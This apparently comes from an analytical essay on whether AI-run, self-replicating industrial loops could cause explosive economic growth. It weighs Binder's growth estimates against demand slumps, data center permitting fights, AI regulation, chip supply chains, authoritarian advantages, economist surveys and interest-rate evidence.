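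Binder expects investors to rush to invest once AGI exists, because an automated factory would cost little more than an ordinary one and need no workers. The first robots would probably earn their owners the most, since they would compete with human workers, while later robots would compete with each other. But returns could stay high for a long time. In von Neumann's model, the return on capital equals the fastest rate at which the economy can grow. Binder estimates this rate at 0.59 per year, continuously compounded, which would give owners a return of 80% a year, mostly in the form of machines.

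### A loop that sells mostly to itself

Owners might not want that many machines. In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), the economist Samuel Hammond argues that if owners spent all their income on more capital, production would outpace consumption and profits would collapse. He compares this to China's ghost cities, where developers built apartments that nobody moved into.

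One answer is that owners can consume later. At a growth rate of 0.59 per year, a loop that reinvests everything for five years can then make 19 times as many consumer goods as at the start. People would probably want them, at least for a while. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That could justify three or four doublings of the whole economy but not ten, so growth beyond that point needs another buyer, such as a government that wants weapons.

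Hammond's objection is stronger as a warning about slumps. Suppose a tenth of the loop's equipment wears out each year while the loop grows at 0.59 per year. Machine makers must build new equipment equal to 69% of the existing stock every year. Orders for machines fall by 43% if owners halve the growth rate, and by 86% if they stop expanding. Suppliers who foresaw this would hesitate to expand, as chip toolmakers have during the current boom.

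But a slump would leave the machines in place, and growth could resume when demand recovered. Hammond himself treats shortfalls in demand as temporary problems that governments and central banks can correct. His argument is therefore a good reason to expect interruptions, but a weaker reason to think the loop would never grow large.

### Permits and local opposition

The economist Matt Clancy expects ordinary rules to cause much of the delay. *The Great Inflection?*, his 2023 debate with Besiroglu, considers laws that make people buy cars from dealers, licenses for plumbers and lawyers, clinical trials, planning permission and environmental reviews. Most of these need not slow a machine-building loop, but every new mine, smelter and power line needs planning permission, and many need an environmental review.

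Data centers show how quickly opposition can grow. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counts at least 75 American projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opponents blocked or delayed between January and March, about as much as in all of 2025. Developers have canceled at least $260 billion of projects this year after sustained local opposition, half of it in the three months to the end of September, according to Heatmap Pro data cited in Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). In an August poll, 75% of Americans said they would oppose a data center near their home, whereas opinion had been about evenly split a year earlier.

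Even small data center projects can be blocked. Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026) reports that the city council in New Brunswick, New Jersey, stopped one less than two weeks after the public learned of it. More than 300 cities, towns and counties have now banned or paused construction, and in July New York stopped issuing state permits for data centers that draw 50 megawatts or more. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) reports that some governments now act before any developer has proposed a project. In Finland, a regulator ordered a Google subsidiary to stop building at two sites until it completes an environmental assessment, according to The Brockovich Report's *Another One Bites The Dust... (& Another One...)*.

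Yet total construction has barely slowed. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* describes an audit by SemiAnalysis, which checked the moratoriums against the records of thousands of projects. SemiAnalysis found likely delays at three, totaling 2.3 gigawatts, and it expects American companies to add 38 gigawatts in 2027. Most moratoriums freeze new applications without revoking old permits, and 22 of the 38 gigawatts are already under construction. Michigan's 45 moratoriums affect almost nothing in the pipeline.

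These counts are compatible because SemiAnalysis looked only at moratoriums, while Heatmap Pro counted individual cancellations. Many of those cancellations were early proposals that a developer could try again elsewhere. At roughly $50 billion per gigawatt, $260 billion is about five gigawatts, or several times that if the announced sums leave out the chips. The audit also omits Texas, where the governor told the state's environmental agency not to issue data center permits. One law firm expects that pause to last until mid-December, when the state's grid operator should finish a review.

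The delays would matter more to a loop that kept growing, because it would soon use up its existing permits. If a loop doubles every year and permits take two years, it must always have applications pending for three times its existing capacity. About half of the data center projects that met local opposition this year were cancelled. If half of the loop's applications also failed, it would need to have applications pending for six times its existing capacity.

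Power supply is also in dispute. In July a House committee voted 52 to 0 for a bill that would make large data centers pay for their own grid upgrades. This could raise their costs but remove one of their neighbors' complaints. A loop could also build its own power plants instead of using the grid, but that would not always free it from political limits. The Texas pause, for example, applies whether or not a project is waiting for a grid connection.

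### Limits on AI itself

Governments could also restrict the AI that runs the machines. In a 2023 review of the arguments about growth, summarized in Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu wrote that limits on large training runs could work, because such runs need so many chips in one place that governments can find them. But Besiroglu estimated that the cost of training a given model falls by about 60% a year. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion today would cost about $100,000 in ten years, and inspectors would have far more places to check.

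Factories such as steelworks will be as hard to hide in ten years as they are now, so a government that wanted to stop an industrial loop could inspect the mines and factories even after it had lost track of the software.

Safety rules might slow the loop without banning anything. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that explosive growth could plausibly be prevented if people had to keep doing a quarter of all tasks because nobody could trust AI with them. For a machine-building loop, the effect would depend on which tasks those were. Approving each factory design would take far fewer people than posting a supervisor beside every robot.

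### Whether one permissive country is enough

Binder accepts that regulation will slow the build-out but thinks it probably can't stop it. He argues that if one American state bans the robots, builders will move to another. If the United States bans them and China does not, China will soon have a much larger industrial base. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from importing or developing the technology, and any country that went ahead would gain enormously.

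Data centers give this some support within one country. *The Economist*'s Archie Hall, whom Tom's Hardware quotes, guesses that politics will affect where companies build them more than whether they do. Moving to another country is harder, because few countries make the things a loop would need:

| What the loop needs | Where the leading suppliers are |
|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | Netherlands, with mirrors from Germany |
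| Other chipmaking equipment | United States, Japan |
| Advanced processors | Taiwan, South Korea, United States |
| Memory for AI chips | South Korea, United States |
| Solar panels and their parts | China |
| Humanoid robots | China |

Much of the money for AI also comes from a few American companies. A small country with plenty of sun, ore and goodwill would therefore have to import nearly everything at first, and a handful of governments could block those imports. The Netherlands has already kept ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019, and Binder notes that the US government temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 days after its release.

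Other governments would also have some time to react. Binder points out that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production, but this assumes the rivals start at equal size. A country with 1% of the world's industry would have to double its output every year for almost seven years to match what the rest of the world produces now. Other governments might use that time to copy it rather than stop it.

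The United States or China could probably start explosive growth even if no other country permitted it, but any other country probably could not do so alone. The United States would have to replace Chinese solar panels or burn gas, and China would have to manage with worse chips.

An agreement to hold back would need both the United States and China. It would be easier to enforce than most agreements about software, since the two could watch each other's power plants and factories and control the supply of chips to everyone else, but keeping it in force for decades would be much harder. Besiroglu concedes that regulation has slowed nuclear energy and human genetic modification, but he thinks the gains from AI would be far larger, and so would the pressure to lift any ban. Clancy replies that this assumes AI turns out to be as powerful as Besiroglu expects. The two governments might also bargain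 over the terms of a race. An episode of Forethought's podcast discusses how the prospects of China pulling ahead on Earth and the United States leading in space could shape a deal.

### The case for an authoritarian advantage

In a Forethought conversation about the physical world, Davidson and MacAskill argue that authoritarian regimes might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion. They consider whether such a country could lose the race to AGI and still become dominant in industry.

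The evidence on permits and saving makes this plausible. A government that can ignore local objections could have built the data centers that Americans canceled. It could also hold down consumption. In Binder's calculations, that affects growth more than construction delays do. A country that got AGI a year late would lose only one doubling, which it could make up by reinvesting more.

But democracies can also redirect much of their output when they feel threatened, as the United States did in the Second World War. Governments that can build without asking anyone can also more easily build the wrong things, as the ghost cities suggest. One reader of the Forethought post argued that without prices, even a very capable AI planner would struggle to learn what people want. This problem is more serious for consumer goods than for steel. The chip supply may matter most, because democracies hold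 nearly all of the most advanced part of it.

The advantage could also shrink because democracies that automate quickly might become less democratic. Binder warns that governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and that full automation would remove the need for both.

### What economists and forecasters expect

Most published forecasts are of GDP, and the lowest assume that AI can do fairly little. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, according to Karger and colleagues. He judged that most of the tasks AI could affect either had low value or could not yet be automated reliably. Binder objects that such estimates essentially hold AI at its 2023 abilities for ten years. They also leave out robots that build robots, so they can't be used to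 predict how fast a closed loop would grow.

Karger and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people to assume different levels of AI. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public. In their "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and robots can work in any factory. These are the median forecasts of US GDP growth per year:

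| Group | 2025–2029, all things considered | 2025–2029, rapid AI progress | 2045–2049, all things considered | 2045–2049, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Skilled forecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average. Even if they became certain of it, their forecast for the late 2040s would rise by only one percentage point and stay far below 30%.

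Their reasons included the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity, an aging population, and the time it takes to build power plants, data centers and robot factories. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, some also noted that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. The United States reached that rate only briefly, during World War II and under government orders.

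The survey is weaker evidence about a closed loop than the scenario suggests. When respondents departed from the scenario's wording, they mostly assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robots. In the rapid scenario, economists still expected 8% of the labor force to have blue-collar jobs in 2050, down from about 13%, so they were not imagining industry without workers. Only about 3% of the experts Karger and colleagues invited finished the survey, and they saw historical growth rates on the screen as they answered. The survey had no questions about the output of steel, machines or electricity.

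### Whether the dispute is about AI or economics

Karger and colleagues' survey found that about 98% of economists' disagreement about GDP growth around 2030 came from different views of what would happen to the economy within each AI scenario, rather than how likely each scenario was. Tom Cunningham, whom they quote, concluded in 2025 that forecasters by contrast disagree mainly about how capable AI will become. The 98% figure probably overstates the role of economic effects, because two people could both choose the "rapid" scenario while picturing very different AI systems.

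In their 2023 debate, Clancy and Besiroglu both assumed AI that could do most or all human tasks, but Clancy gave explosive growth a 10–20% chance and Besiroglu gave it 65%. Besiroglu put the chance of such AI arriving this century at about 80%. Multiplying his two figures gives 52%, consistent with the "about even" odds that he and Erdil gave that year for explosive growth by 2100. Karger and colleagues describe those odds as conditional on AI that can replace human labor, but in Epoch AI's summary they include the chance that such AI never arrives.

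Some skeptics become much more open to rapid growth when they assume capable robots. Benjamin Jones thought growth of 30% very unlikely, but he told Understanding AI, for *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth*, that robots with human physical and mental abilities could produce "really rapid growth".

Forecasts of AI's abilities have since moved sharply. On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because AI is helping. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive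 model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would have so large an effect by November.

Others think they have moved too far. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites data from inside OpenAI and Google showing that the length of real tasks AI can finish has grown much more slowly than forecasts based on benchmarks predict. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such AI researchers in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to them existed by the end of 2028.

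These forecasts cover office and research work, not GDP or physical output. They suggest the economists' 14% is low for the cognitive half of the rapid scenario, but they provide much less evidence about robots. In February, a second panel gave rapid progress a higher probability, but its economic forecasts hardly changed.

### What interest rates can reveal

If investors expected explosive growth, interest rates would be higher. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them higher rates. In the Ramsey model, with an η of 1.5, each extra percentage point of expected consumption growth adds 1.5 points to the interest rate.

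If everyone were certain that consumption would grow 0.24 per year faster than usual during the last ten of the next 30 years, the 30-year interest rate would be 12 percentage points higher. Long-term US government bonds paid roughly 2% to 3% above inflation in 2024 and 2025, so investors were clearly not certain of anything like this.

But a small chance of the same boom would barely show in interest rates. A 10% chance would cut the value of a 30-year bond by about a tenth, which adds only a third of a percentage point to its annual yield. Changes in government borrowing can easily move rates by more than that. Even a 50% chance would add only about 2.2 points.

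This test also depends on consumption. If the loop mostly made more machines, savers would not expect to be much richer, and this effect would be weak. Interest rates could still rise, though, because few people would lend to a government at 3% if they could earn 80% by owning part of the loop.
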